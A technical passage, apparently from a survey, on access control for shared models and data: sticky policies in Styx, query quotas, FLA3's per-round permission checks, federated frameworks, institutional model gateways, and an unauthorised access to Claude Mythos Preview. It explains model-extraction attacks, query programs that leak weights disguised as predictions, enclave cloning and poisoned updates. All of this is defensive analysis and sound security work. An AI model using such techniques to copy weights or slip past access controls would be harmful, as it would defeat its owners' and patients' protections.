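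SPEAR-Q, a system built by Nazir and colleagues, could supply part of this. Several nodes evaluate the sticky policy independently and sign their decisions, and the system releases the data only if a strict majority approves. With one node at each hospital, a dishonest hospital couldn't approve a request alone. In tests with health data, all 9,000 requests completed, and the system refused access when it could reach too few nodes. However, each node has one vote, so the hospitals would have to adapt the system to vote by share. SPEAR-Q also has no sandbox to control what a recipient does with the data after release.

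### Enforcing a query quota

The training program in the worked example attaches a new policy to the model. Only hospitals A, B and C may use the model, and only with the approved query and fine-tuning programs. Query quotas are based on the number of records each hospital supplied, so A may send 10 queries a minute, and B and C may send 5 each.

When B sends a query, its query program requests access to the model from the middleware. The policy engine checks the program's hash, confirms that the program's owner is on the list and updates B's query rate. If this is B's sixth query within a minute, the middleware rejects it. Otherwise the program runs the model and returns an answer to B that has no policy attached.

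The sandbox is less useful for queries than for training because the answer leaves the TEE unprotected. A malicious query program could return the model's weights piece by piece, disguised as predictions. The policy can prevent this only by allowing programs with an approved hash, so the hospitals have to inspect the query program. This is probably manageable, because a query program can be short. A firm's trade secrets are more likely to be in the training code, whose output leaves the sandbox only in an encrypted package.

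The policy also identifies the hospital but not the doctor, so if a doctor leaves hospital B, B has to close the account itself. *A Policy Profile for Croissant* (2026), which attaches policies to datasets, has a similar gap, because a policy that travels with the data can't establish whether the person asking is still authorised.

A per-minute query limit slows leakage only a little. Ten queries a minute is 14,400 a day. The attack described earlier, on the politician, needs 20 queries, which A could send in two minutes and B in four.

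Simple models are also easy to copy. A logistic regression model with n inputs has n weights, w, and one constant, b. If it returns an exact probability p for an input x, the user learns that

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w · x + b.

With 30 inputs, the model has 31 unknown numbers, so 31 well-chosen queries are enough to solve for them. Hospital B could do this in just over six minutes. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) demonstrated copying attacks against services run by Amazon and BigML. It found that returning only the predicted class makes copying less effective but doesn't prevent it.

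Explanations can leak even more. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to an input that would change the answer. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a single counterfactual explanation can reveal all the parameters of a linear classifier, depending on how the system measures distance, and a quota can't stop an attack that needs only one query. Quotas are more useful for large neural networks, which take far more queries to imitate. Limiting the total number of queries would help more than limiting queries per minute. *A Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Distributed Computing Environments* (2025) also describes monitoring for unusual query patterns, which the example policy doesn't include.

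It isn't clear that Styx can count queries reliably either. The policy engine keeps the count, but Zhao and colleagues don't explain how several copies of the middleware would share it. On SGX, whoever controls a machine's operating system can start several copies of the same enclave, and the hardware can't distinguish between them. If hospital B ran five copies, each with its own count, it could send 25 queries a minute.

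Briongos, Karame and colleagues (2026), in *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications*, examined 72 applications and found 14 vulnerable to cloning attacks. Three of the 14 used counters that stop an attacker from restoring an old state but don't prevent parallel copies. Styx was not among the 72. The key delegator or another trusted service could keep one count for all copies, though every query would then wait for the service's reply.

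### Enforcing ownership of a fine-tuned model

The model's policy has two output constraints for fine-tuning. The custodian of the new model must still be D, and the new policy must contain every constraint in the old one. The hospital that does the fine-tuning may add more constraints.

Suppose hospital A fine-tunes the model on its more sensitive records and adds a rule that only A may use the result. The middleware enforces the old and new rules together, so the permitted users are

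{A, B, C} ∩ {A} = {A}.

A now has a private model, still limited to 10 queries a minute.

Suppose A would rather sell access to an outside hospital, E. It could add a rule that permits A and E, but the old rule still applies, so E gets no access because {A, B, C} ∩ {A, E} = {A}. If A deletes the old rule or the quota, the new policy no longer contains every original constraint, and the middleware refuses to release the model. Any model later fine-tuned from this one inherits the constraints, so permissions can only become narrower.

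This protects the other hospitals well, but it protects A less. D, not A, holds the key to a model trained on A's most sensitive records, so A depends on D being properly run. A also has to remember to add the rule that keeps B and C out, because the base model's policy doesn't require it. A could avoid the risk of forgetting by putting the rule in the output constraints of the sensitive records.

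The design also makes policies awkward to change later. If the hospitals vote to let outsiders query the base model, existing fine-tuned models keep their own copies of the old policy. Withdrawing permission may also be slow, because the middleware stores keys after the first request. A copy that is already running may keep working after a delegator refuses further requests.

### Speed

Zhao and colleagues tested the prototype on one server with 2 gigabytes of enclave memory. Three simulated hospitals trained a support vector machine to classify breast tumours. The public dataset has 569 cases, each with 30 measurements of cell nuclei, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Breast Cancer Wisconsin (Diagnostic)* (1995). Each hospital supplied three copies of the dataset, for a total of nine packages.

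| Step | Average time |
|---|---|
| Loading a package, including attestation and the key request | 135.4 ms |
| Loading a package when the key is already there | 0.1 ms |
| Checking the input policies | 2.1 ms |
| Checking the output policy and packaging the model | 1.9 ms |

Attestation takes up nearly all of the 135 milliseconds, a delay that Zhao and colleagues compare to that of a normal encrypted web connection. Hospital A owned the training program and already had its own keys, so only the first packages from B and C needed a request.

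These delays are negligible for a training run, but the dataset was tiny. The 10,000 scans in the running example take up 2 terabytes, about 1,000 times the prototype's enclave memory. Results for larger networks, with up to 100 programs and 100 key delegators, come from a simulation based on the measured times. The delay per package fell as each program loaded more packages, because attestation happens only once. For one program that requests 1,024 keys from one delegator, the measured times imply about 135 + 1,024 × 0.18 = 319 milliseconds, or 0.3 milliseconds per package.

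The sandbox can slow the computation itself much more. On NBench, a set of standard processor tests, programs compiled to WebAssembly took on average 2.2 times as long as ordinary programs. Most took about 1.5 times as long, but the neural-network test was one of the two that slowed down most. The researchers got these speeds by translating the WebAssembly into machine code in advance, which they warn could weaken the sandbox.

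Moving the heavy computation into a trusted library outside the sandbox avoided most of the slowdown. With libonnx, a library that runs trained models, six small models took 0.9 to 1.1 times as long as normal, averaging 1.03. But the hospitals then have to trust the library as much as the middleware. This is reasonable for a widely used open-source library, but much less so for a firm's private training code, which would have to stay in the slower sandbox.

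### Graphics processors and attacks on the hardware

Styx can't enforce policies on graphics processors (GPUs), which rules out training most large models. Even the 16-gigabyte language model from earlier sections is about eight times the size of the prototype's enclave memory. Zhao and colleagues say the design would also work in a TEE that protects a whole virtual machine, but the partners would then have to trust an operating system as well.

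The performance overhead of protected GPUs is no longer the main obstacle. Asad and Grunseid found that protection didn't reduce the usable memory of NVIDIA's B200 GPUs. *EnclaveX* (2026) combines protected processors and GPUs to run an 8-billion-parameter language model, and adds no measurable slowdown beyond that of the protected hardware itself. It does this by handling attestation and otherwise leaving the model alone. Styx would have to do more, because its middleware needs to control everything a program sends to the GPU and gets back from it.

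The design also assumes that the TEE hardware is secure, and it leaves covert channels out of scope. A malicious training program could, for instance, vary the processor's load in a pattern that encodes patient records, and someone monitoring the machine from outside could decode it. The sandbox controls what the program reads and writes but doesn't hide the processor's load.

Physical attacks are a more immediate concern. Intel lists the test server's processor as a third-generation Xeon Scalable. In 2025, researchers broke SGX on that generation with two physical attacks, one a forerunner of the TEE.Fail attack described earlier. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that TEE.Fail itself works on newer generations. Intel acknowledges that the attacks can expose the keys that sign attestation evidence, but considers such attacks outside the scope of SGX's protection. With one of these keys,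 an attacker could pass off an ordinary computer as a genuine Styx machine, and the key delegators would send it the keys to the records and the model.

This matters more in Styx than in an ordinary cloud, because a hospital may run the middleware on its own premises. The person with physical access to the machine could then work for a partner that wants the weights. Intel advises those who rely on attestation to check how well a machine is physically protected, and says that owners can prove which machines they control. The hospitals could have their key delegators accept only machines at the computing centre, but they would again have to trust its staff.

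## FLA3: checking permissions throughout federated training

Styx checks a policy every time a program reads or writes data, whereas federated training systems often check a hospital's credentials only when its computer joins, if at all. This can go wrong even when everyone acts in good faith.

Suppose the ethics committee at hospital B has approved the cancer study until 30 June 2027, and training is still running on 1 July. Nobody has entered the deadline into the hospital's computer, so it keeps training the shared model on patients' scans and sending updates. The scans never leave the hospital, and the traffic through its firewall looks the same as the day before, but the hospital no longer has permission to process the scans for this study.

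FLA3 (federated learning with authentication, authorisation and accounting) aims to prevent this. Researchers presented it in March 2026. It came out of work by BloodCounts!, an international consortium that develops diagnostic tools from routine blood tests, and Flower Labs, which makes the federated learning framework Flower. *Announcing BloodCounts! and Flower Partnership* (Zhang, Roberts and colleagues, 2025) had reported the first results of that collaboration a year earlier.

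Several of FLA3's developers had previously reviewed 89 published methods for federated learning in healthcare. They found that 87 had no way to confirm that a computer joining the training belonged to an approved institution (node authentication). The review covered research methods, not live hospital systems, which may have added their own checks.

### Five requirements

The developers drew up five requirements from research rules and privacy laws in the UK, the EU, the US and India:

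1. Ethics committees and regulators approve institutions, so each computer has to prove which institution it belongs to.
2. Approval for one study does not extend to another.
3. An institution may do only what its role allows. In FLA3, a participant can train and evaluate the model, and an observer can only evaluate it.
4. Permission ends automatically when the ethics approval, the study or the data-sharing agreement ends.
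5. The system records every action that matters for security, so that an auditor can trace who did what.

The developers were mainly worried about partners that have valid credentials but no valid approval. Such a partner might have let its approval lapse, or might try to train when it is only allowed to observe. It might also leave information out of a request, hoping the system will still grant the request.

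### One rule, written out

FLA3 uses attribute-based access control, and administrators write the rules in XACML, a standard policy language. In plain words, the rule for hospital B might be:

*Hospital B may train and evaluate the model in the rare-cancer study, as a participant, until the end of 30 June 2027, provided that the study itself has not ended.*

More formally, a request has four parts: the institution n, the action a, the study σ and the current time τ. FLA3 permits it only if all three of these conditions hold:

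- **Study:** τ < exp(σ), where exp(σ) is the time the study's approval ends.
- **Membership:** n is a member of σ, and τ < expiry(n, σ), the time its membership ends.
- **Role:** n is a participant if a is "train", and a participant or an observer if a is "evaluate".

Suppose the study runs until the end of 2027 and a fourth hospital, D, joins as an observer until then. FLA3 would decide as follows:

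| Request | Study | Membership | Role | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B asks to train on 29 June 2027 | Valid | Valid | Allowed | Permit |
| B asks to train on 1 July 2027 | Valid | Expired | Allowed | Refuse |
| B asks to train in a different study on 29 June | Valid | Not a member | Allowed | Refuse |
| D asks to evaluate on 1 July 2027 | Valid | Valid | Allowed | Permit |
| D asks to train on 1 July 2027 | Valid | Valid | Not allowed | Refuse |
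| B's request on 29 June names no study | Unknown | Unknown | Allowed | Refuse |

The last row shows what engineers call failing closed. If an attribute is missing or malformed, FLA3 refuses the request.

The published formula is slightly inconsistent with the design, because it gives each institution only one role, while the design is supposed to let a hospital be a participant in one study and an observer in another. The partners would need to record each institution's role in each study separately.

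The rules also depend on somebody entering the right dates. If the ethics committee withdrew its approval in April, FLA3 would keep accepting hospital B until an administrator changed the expiry date.

### One round of training

FLA3 adds its checks to Flower's existing structure. Each hospital runs a program called a SuperNode, which communicates with the central server. The first three steps below happen before training starts, and the rest repeat in every round.

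1. Hospital B's SuperNode connects to the server, and each proves its identity with a certificate. **(Identity check.)** The hospital always opens the connection, so its firewall can block all incoming ones.
2. The server asks a policy decision point whether it may activate B's SuperNode. **(First permission check.)**
3. B asks to join the cancer study, and the server consults the decision point again. **(Second permission check.)** If the answer is yes, the SuperNode starts a short-lived program for this study alone.
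4. The server sends out the current model. B's program trains it on the hospital's scans and returns an update.
5. Before merging the updates, the server asks the decision point about every registered hospital, using the current time. **(Third permission check, repeated every round.)**
6. The server merges the updates from the hospitals that passed.

For every decision, the decision point also writes a record of the attributes it evaluated and the outcome.

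In the example from the first section, the hospitals' values for one weight were 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50, and the merged value was 0.26. If B's approval has expired, the server leaves out B's 0.30 and averages the other two in proportion to their scan counts, 6,000 and 1,000. The result is (6,000 × 0.20 + 1,000 × 0.50) / 7,000, or about 0.243. B's updates from earlier rounds still influence the model, but B had approval when it made them.

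An approval can expire during a round. If a round starts at 11 pm on 30 June and takes three hours, B's computer could keep processing scans for two hours after its approval ends at midnight. The server would then reject the update, but the unauthorised processing would already have happened. A timer in B's own SuperNode could stop the program when the approval ends.

The decision point runs only on the central server, so the hospitals have to trust whoever operates it. That operator could change an expiry date or skip a check. If the operator has set up a signing key, the decision point signs each audit record, and anyone with the matching public key can detect a later change. But the signatures don't reveal that someone has deleted a whole record, and an operator who controls the key could sign a false one. The hospitals could reduce this risk by keeping their own copies of the log.

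### What other frameworks let a site control

NVIDIA FLARE, another open-source framework, leaves more decisions to the sites. NVIDIA's *Identity Security* describes how each organisation writes its own authorisation policy and enforces it on its own computers. When a new partner joins, the others don't have to update theirs. A hospital can also limit the computing resources a job may use and filter what leaves its site. Its filters run before any the researcher added.

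FLARE's authorisation rules mostly concern people. With the conditions in NVIDIA's *Federated Authorization*, a hospital can require that a user belongs to a particular organisation, submitted the job, or is a named person. It can't use these conditions to set an end date.

FLARE can now also separate studies. NVIDIA's *What's New in FLARE v2.8.0* describes deployments that host several studies, each with its own sites and administrators. The server rejects a job sent to a site outside its study. If a hospital runs jobs in containers, each job can access only the datasets configured for its study. The separation is much weaker if the hospital runs jobs as ordinary processes, because each job inherits the settings of the program that started it, including passwords for other studies. NVIDIA's *Multi-Study Support* recommends separate deployments for partners who need stronger isolation.

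FLARE differs from FLA3 mainly in what happens when an approval ends. A FLARE study has no end date in its configuration, so an operator has to remember to remove a hospital, which they can do while the server is running. Removing an administrator can be harder, because their certificate can itself list the studies they may join. That access lasts until the certificate expires, even if the operator takes their name off the study's list. NVIDIA's provisioning tool issues certificates for 360 days, so an administrator who received one with study access on 1 March 2027 could still log in to the study almost eight months after 30 June. If their role allowed it, they could also add other people during that time, and those people would stay in the study until someone removed them.

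NVIDIA leaves ethics approval to the partners. A hospital could still enforce a deadline itself, because FLARE accepts custom components that can block a job. Such a component could, for example, look up the study in the hospital's register of approvals. This would give the hospital more control than FLA3 does, but every hospital would have to build and maintain its own check. NVIDIA's roadmap lists short-lived keys that work for only one job as a possible feature for early 2027.

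Without FLA3, Flower's server by default confirms that each SuperNode holds the key it claims to hold, but lets any SuperNode connect. An operator can switch on a stricter mode, described in Flower's *Authenticate SuperNodes*, which admits only SuperNodes with registered keys. Registration isn't tied to a study or an end date, and an operator has to cancel it by hand. Cancellation is permanent, so a hospital that renews its approval a week late would need a new pair of keys, whereas under FLA3 an administrator would only have to change a date.

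Flower (2026) has since introduced a preview feature that lets each site list the reviewers it trusts and block any training program they haven't signed. A signature applies to one version, so a developer can't change the program after the review. Without such a system, 100 hospitals might each have to review the same program, and the least careful review would determine how secure the federation was. The feature complements FLA3, whose rules cover who may train and until when, but not what the code does. A reviewer's signature doesn't mean that an ethics committee has approved the program for a particular study.

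Other frameworks also leave this decision to the site. *A Technical Policy Blueprint for Trustworthy Decentralized AI* (Kassem, Cansiz and colleagues, 2025) describes Fed-BioMed, where each site approves a training plan before it runs and can withdraw a dataset at any time. In Apheris, a commercial system, the data owner specifies who may run which computations on a dataset, and within what limits.

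Partners who use several of these frameworks would have to write the same rule separately for each one. Kassem and colleagues, who include staff from NVIDIA, Flower and Apheris, propose shared policy templates in languages such as XACML. A user would first submit evidence, such as signatures from the data owners, to a policy engine. The engine would issue a digital permit, and the software guarding the data or model would only have to verify it. Policies would be easier to change because nobody would need to reconfigure that software. But the permits would have to be short-lived, or a hospital's approval could expire while its permit was still valid.

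The frameworks also keep different records. FLARE writes one line of text per event, listing the user, action and job. Flower's optional log adds the user's network address and a fingerprint of the program. FLA3 also records the attributes used in each decision, which would help an auditor work out why the server accepted hospital B on a particular day.

### What the developers tested

The developers first tested the rules with 47 artificial requests. Of these, 28 covered ordinary decisions, such as whether an observer may train. The other 19 were attempts to get around the rules, for example by omitting an attribute, supplying it twice or sending a request at the exact moment of expiry. The decision point gave the expected answer every time. This is good evidence that it applies these rules correctly, but these requests didn't test whether someone could bypass the decision point.

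They then installed the platform at five institutions in the UK, the Netherlands, India and The Gambia, which showed that it can run at sites with different laws, computers and network restrictions. FLA3 supports both containers, which some hospitals require, and direct installation, which others prefer. It is also meant to suit the research enclaves described earlier. However, the five institutions had not yet trained a model together because they were still waiting for approvals.

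The accuracy results come from a separate simulation. The developers used 54,446 blood samples from 35,315 people in INTERVAL, a trial of blood donors in England, and treated its 25 donation centres as separate sites. They trained a small neural network to detect iron deficiency from a routine blood count. The training method, FedMAP, lets each centre adapt the shared model to its own donors.

| Training method | Mean AUC across centres |
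|---|---|
| Each centre alone | 0.845 |
| Federated | 0.872 |
| All data pooled | 0.872 |

The AUC measures how well the model separates donors with iron deficiency from the rest. Federated training improved it by 0.027 on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.019 to 0.036. The AUC rose at 24 of the 25 centres, and the exception had started with the highest AUC, 0.898. Centres with weaker models gained most. The gap in median AUC between the best and worst English regions shrank from 0.117 to 0.065.

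The developers conclude that enforcing the rules doesn't reduce accuracy. The simulation is weak evidence for this, because the checks affect the model only when they exclude a participant, and the developers report no run in which a centre's approval expired. If a large centre dropped out halfway, accuracy might well fall. The results show that these 25 centres had a good reason to train together. It's less clear whether hospitals in four countries would gain as much, since their patients and laboratory equipment probably differ more than those of English donation centres.

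The developers didn't measure how much time the checks add, but it is probably very little. Each round needs one decision per hospital. If each decision took about 2 milliseconds, as the input check did in Styx, 25 centres would add about 50 milliseconds per round.

### What the checks don't cover

FLA3 controls who may send an update but doesn't inspect its contents. Suppose hospital C has valid approval and sends a value of 50 for the weight in the earlier example, where an honest value would be 0.50. Although C supplied only a tenth of the scans, the merged value with all three hospitals taking part becomes 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 50 = 5.21, about 20 times the 0.26 it should be.

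The developers recommend adding robust aggregation, which limits the influence of extreme updates. A simple version takes the median of the hospitals' values, which here would be 0.30. However, a hospital with unusual patients may send unusual but valid updates, and the shared model would then learn less from them.

The developers say FLA3 could be combined with secure aggregation, which hides individual updates from the server much as Citadel's masks do, but they haven't tested this. The combination could fail if FLA3 rejected hospital B's update just before merging, because the masks from the Citadel example would no longer cancel out. The remaining two, 50 and −30, would make the total 20 too high. The server would have to check permissions before assigning the masks, or use a method that still works when a hospital's update is missing.

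Finally, FLA3 has no control over what a hospital does with its copy of the model outside the federation. Hospital B still has the latest version after the server excludes it, and an observer such as hospital D normally needs a copy to evaluate the model on its own records.

NVIDIA similarly leaves ownership of the finished model to the partners' contracts, but FLARE can run training inside a TEE at each site so that the site's staff can't copy the weights. FLARE already supports this on AMD processors, and NVIDIA planned to add support for Intel's by the end of 2026. Every hospital would need suitable hardware, and the partners would still have to agree on who may use the model once training ends.

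## Model gateways at research computing centres

Research computing centres increasingly run models on their own machines and let researchers at other institutions query them through a gateway. Because the partner institutions never receive a model's weights, they can't keep a copy after the project ends.

Argonne National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy (DOE) laboratory near Chicago, runs one of the best-documented model gateways. *FIRST* (Tanikanti, Côté and colleagues, 2025) describes the software behind it, the Federated Inference Resource Scheduling Toolkit. The service started in July 2024 on Argonne's Sophia cluster. It mostly offers models that anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama, along with AuroraGPT, which Argonne developed for scientific work.

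Argonne has since opened the service to outsiders. *New AI Inference Service Now Ready for Science at Argonne* (Woodie, 2026) reports that researchers at 12 DOE laboratories can use it if they work on the Genesis Mission, a national programme for AI in science. Argonne adds them to a list, and they log in with their existing accounts.

### One request, from login to answer

Suppose Argonne has added a chemist at Brookhaven National Laboratory to the list, and the chemist wants to ask AuroraGPT a question. The steps below combine the published design with *Globus Setup*, an administrator guide from the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF).

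1. The chemist signs in through Globus Auth, an identity service that works with the login systems of more than 1,100 institutions. It sends the chemist to Brookhaven's own login page, so Argonne never handles the password.
2. Globus Auth issues an access token, a digital pass that lasts 48 hours. (It has nothing to do with the word fragments, also called tokens, that a language model produces.) The chemist's software attaches the pass to every request.
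3. The request reaches the gateway, which runs on a virtual machine separate from the cluster. The gateway asks Globus Auth whether the pass is valid and looks up which groups the chemist belongs to.
4. If the administrators have limited AuroraGPT to certain groups, the gateway checks that the chemist is in one of them. It also checks the format of the request, applies a rate limit and logs the activity.
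5. The gateway turns the request into a call that names a function to run and a destination. It sends the call to a relay service, Globus Compute, using the gateway's own credential instead of the chemist's.
6. Globus Compute checks that credential and forwards the call to a program on Sophia, known as an endpoint.
7. The endpoint confirms that it may run this function. If AuroraGPT isn't loaded, the endpoint asks the cluster's job scheduler for graphics processors and loads the weights, which can take 10 to 15 minutes. The function then passes the question to the model.
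8. The answer returns through the relay and the gateway to the chemist.

This route is slower than direct access when traffic is light. In a test with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and one request per second, the median answer took 9.2 seconds through the gateway, compared with 3.0 seconds for requests sent straight to the model server. When the researchers sent 1,000 requests at once, the gateway was faster, taking 46.9 seconds compared with 80.2. It held requests in a queue, which kept the model server from being overloaded.

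### Why researchers can't reach the clusters directly

Sophia's endpoints accept calls from only one account, and the administrators hold that account's secret. A researcher without the secret has to go through the gateway and its checks.

Each endpoint runs only the functions that the administrators have registered, even for a caller who has the secret. Globus Compute is a general tool for running Python functions on remote computers, so without this limit a caller could send a program that copies a model's weights to an outside server. The registered functions do a few fixed jobs, such as passing a prompt to a model and returning the answer. Styx restricts queries to approved programs for the same reason.

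Running everything under one account has a drawback for large jobs. A researcher can submit up to 150,000 requests in a single file. ALCF requires that file to be in a particular project's storage space or in a folder that every user of the system can read, presumably because the service reads the file under its own account and not the researcher's. A folder open to every user would be unsuitable for a hospital's patient records.

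### What the shared credential means for trust

Every call reaches Sophia with the same credential, so the cluster cannot independently verify who made it. The gateway is the main place where an individual's rights are checked. An attacker who took over the gateway could query any model, regardless of the group rules. Someone who stole the shared credential could do the same from elsewhere without appearing in the gateway's log.

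ALCF's *Globus Compute + vLLM Setup* tells administrators to put the same account ID and secret on the gateway and on every machine that runs models. This is a reasonable simplification at Argonne, where one laboratory runs both the gateway and the clusters. The developers' test of spreading requests over several clusters also used only Argonne machines. The arrangement would be much worse for three hospitals that each connected their own cluster. An administrator at hospital A could read the secret and probably use it to query the models at hospital B, so the hospitals would need a separate credential for each cluster.

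Alternatively, each hospital could run its own gateway. In *AI4EOSC* (2025), a European platform for scientific AI, each provider has a gateway for its own models, and a central gateway combines them behind a single address. A provider could then refuse a request that the central gateway had accepted, but it would still need a reliable way to identify the sender.

The relay adds another party to trust. The Globus team runs it on Amazon's cloud, so questions and answers pass through machines that Argonne doesn't control. Only the computation avoids commercial cloud infrastructure, although FIRST's developers present the system as a private option that doesn't rely on it. They describe no encryption that would hide the contents from the relay, so a hospital should assume that the relay's operators could read a question about a patient.

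According to Salim (2026), in *ALCF Inference Service*, Argonne's gateway now connects directly to two clusters, Metis and Minerva, and uses the Globus Compute relay only for requests to Sophia. An earlier Argonne presentation gives speed as the benefit of the direct connection to Metis, but the connection also keeps message contents away from an outside service.

Users can also keep their access after the reason for granting it has ended. Argonne requires a new login every 30 days. Between logins, the user's software can renew the 48-hour pass automatically. Suppose the chemist logs in on 1 March and leaves Brookhaven on 2 March. Even if Brookhaven closes the account that day, the chemist could probably keep querying models until 31 March unless somebody also removed them from Argonne's list. FLA3 reduces this risk in federated training by checking an expiry date in every round.

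### How much people use it

In about ten months, 76 users sent the service 8.7 million requests, and the models generated over 10 billion tokens (word fragments). More than half of the requests (4.6 million) arrived in 49 batches. *Deploying AI Inference Services at ALCF* (Tanikanti, Uram and colleagues, 2025) reports that by December 2025 the totals had reached about 220 users, 10 million requests and over 11 billion tokens. The number of users had almost tripled, while total requests had grown by about 15%.

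Argonne doesn't appear to have published a newer count. SambaNova, which supplies the hardware for Metis, puts the laboratory's use of AI agents at about 200 billion tokens a month, but that figure doesn't measure the gateway's traffic. e-INFRA CZ, which provides computing for Czech researchers, runs a similar national service and reports more than 1,700 users and over 100 billion tokens.

The first set of figures gives an average of about 114,000 requests per user, so most of them must have come from scripts. The largest use in December 2025 was generating synthetic data for science. In a log, a researcher collecting millions of answers for that purpose looks much like one collecting them to train an imitation of the model. This hardly matters when most of the models are free to download, but it would matter a great deal for the hospitals' private model, which would need far tighter limits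 than Argonne's users would accept.

### Access lists and token budgets at DHinfra

DHinfra, an Austrian computing platform for the humanities, has more detailed controls, although a team equivalent to about 1.5 full-time staff built and runs it. *Design and Operation of a Federated GPU Cluster for Digital Humanities* (Atzenhofer-Baumgartner, Fleischhacker and colleagues, 2026) describes its machines at two sites, Graz and Krems. Researchers at partner institutions can query models with a key tied to one project, without needing an account on the cluster. This is the most popular way to use the platform.

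Each model in the catalogue is either public or private, and each private model has a list of permitted users. When a query arrives, the platform uses the key to identify the sender and project. It deletes any identity details the sender has added to the request, so nobody can pose as a colleague. The gateway then checks the model's access list, the project's remaining budget and the number of queries the model is already handling.

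Every project has a daily and a weekly budget, measured in tokens:

budget = number of members × default allowance per person

Suppose a project has five historians and the default allowance is 200,000 tokens per person per day. Together they have a daily budget of 1,000,000 tokens. Each model has a cost factor, so if a small model's factor is 0.5, the same budget covers 2,000,000 of its tokens. If a sixth historian joins at noon, the budget stays the same until midnight. When a query exhausts the budget, the gateway lets the answer finish and rejects the next query.

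The whole project shares one budget, so a single member can use all of it. The budget helps share out expensive hardware but does little to protect training data, since the 20 queries in the attack on the politician's health record would barely reduce the budget. The access list would be more useful to the hospitals than the budget.

DHinfra probably also ends access faster than Argonne does. The platform regularly checks its records against the identity system and revokes the keys of people who have left a project. The gateway caches a successful key check for 60 seconds, so a revoked key should stop working within about a minute.

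Another precaution is to keep the public-facing service from making changes to the cluster itself, such as adding a project member or granting a login. The service only records the request. Once someone approves the request, a separate program on the cluster's side collects it and makes the change. The service therefore holds no cluster credentials that an attacker could steal. An attacker who controlled the service might still be able to forge an approval, because the separate program takes its instructions from the service.

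Atzenhofer-Baumgartner and colleagues have not worked out how to let each institution set quotas for its own members. If hospital A wanted to limit its doctors to 50 queries a day, the gateway would need to identify which users belong to hospital A. The designers want a single authority on membership, and they fear that each institution with its own quotas would become another authority on who its members are.

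### Outsiders reach a restricted model: Claude Mythos Preview

An approved list can also fail because of people who work for the listed organisations or the host. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it described as better than its competitors at finding software vulnerabilities. The recipients included Amazon, Apple, Cisco and JPMorgan Chase, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. Anthropic wanted them to strengthen their defences before attackers could obtain such a model.

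On 21 April, Bloomberg reported that a few members of a private online forum had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced it. They could query it, but no coverage suggests they obtained the weights. They reportedly used it regularly, but not for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, says that one of them worked as a contractor for Anthropic. The group had also guessed where to find the model, with help from information hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company. Two suppliers may have contributed to the failure.

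The access became public because the group told journalists about it. The Next Web reports that the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems, and said it had found no sign of a breach beyond those systems. It did not publicly confirm the rest of Bloomberg's account. Bloomberg reported that the group still had access when the story was published. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the result of its investigation or said what it changed.

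The evidence that outsiders reached the model is fairly strong, but the account of how they did it rests mainly on one news organisation's reporting. If that account is right, the supplier's systems let anyone who could log in and knew where the model was use it, without checking whether they had permission for that model. FIRST's group check and DHinfra's list for private models would both address this, but neither would help if an authorised user shared their access. The hospitals would have the same problem with any contractor who has an account from one of them, so they should at least agree on whether "staff of hospital A" includes contractors.

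### The American Science Cloud and its missing store

A gateway controls who may query a finished model. Partners who want to keep improving a model together also need somewhere to store each new version.

The American Science Cloud (AmSC), the DOE's platform for connecting its laboratories' data, models and computers, doesn't yet provide this. Its gateway gives researchers access to commercial and open-weight models that it hosts. It also offers project-scoped tokens, which each work for only one project, so a researcher on two projects can't use the token for a materials study to reach the model in a cancer study.

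*Federated Learning on the American Science Cloud using APPFL* (Li, Chunduru and colleagues, 2026) examined in September 2026 whether laboratories, universities and companies could use the platform for federated training. They judged that the project-scoped tokens were already good enough to control who takes part. However, the gateway had no model store that users could write to. Federated training requires researchers to save an improved model for their partners in every round, but they could only query the models already in the catalogue.

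The researchers propose a store that keeps the model from each round and records which sites contributed to it. New entries would not replace old ones, so a partner could trace a sudden drop in accuracy to the round where it began. They also suggest a shared service that merges updates on demand for groups without their own server, and have built a prototype at a DOE computing centre. Several of them develop APPFL, the training software that the plan would bring to AmSC, so they have an interest in its adoption. But the lack of a store for past models would be a problem for any federated training software.

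Li and colleagues leave open what the records should contain, which part of the DOE should run the store, and whether the store should keep complete models or only the changes between rounds. Storing 100 complete versions of the 16-gigabyte language model from earlier sections would take 1.6 terabytes.

The proposal's permissions would also need more work. A project's token can control who may deposit or retrieve models, but anyone who retrieves a model holds its weights. A project that includes the three hospitals and the visiting researcher would need to give its members different permissions, so that the researcher could query the model but not download it.

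### Why fine-tuning is harder to govern than queries

Querying a model does not change it. The gateway can check permission once, run the same registered function for everyone and return a short answer. Argonne's service works this way. It offers chat, text completion and similar functions, but not fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning requires more from the host. The job has to read the new training records, so their owners need a say as well as the model's owners. It may run for hours, and permission could expire before it finishes. Researchers also tend to want their own training code or settings, so the administrators would have to register a function that is flexible enough to be useful but cannot send the weights or the records elsewhere. The result is a new model, which needs storage, an owner and an access rule.

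The access rule is easy to get wrong. In ALCF's guide, each model's entry in the gateway lists its name, its cluster, the function that runs it and the groups that may use it, but not the model or data it was made from. Suppose hospital B fine-tunes the cancer detector, and an administrator adds the new version but leaves the group field empty, as it is in the guide's examples. Everyone who can log in could presumably query it, even if the original was restricted to one group. Mahiru would have blocked access because the rule was missing, and Styx would have required the new version to keep the original's restrictions. A gateway could adopt either approach, but only if someone reliably recorded which models and data went into each new version.

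## Who may use a model fine-tuned on restricted documents

When an administrator adds a fine-tuned model to a gateway, somebody has to decide who goes on its access list. In *Position*, Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) propose deriving the list from the training data. They have in mind a single company whose documents already carry permission lists. If the company fine-tunes a language model on its personnel files and lets everyone query it, staff who can't open those files may still learn what is in them, since a paraphrase of the pay policy reveals as much as the original text.

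Under their rule, a person may use a fine-tuned model only if that person may read every document in its fine-tuning data. Let A(d) be the set of people on the permission list of document d. For a model M fine-tuned on a set of documents T,

users(M) = ⋂ A(d), taken over every d in T.

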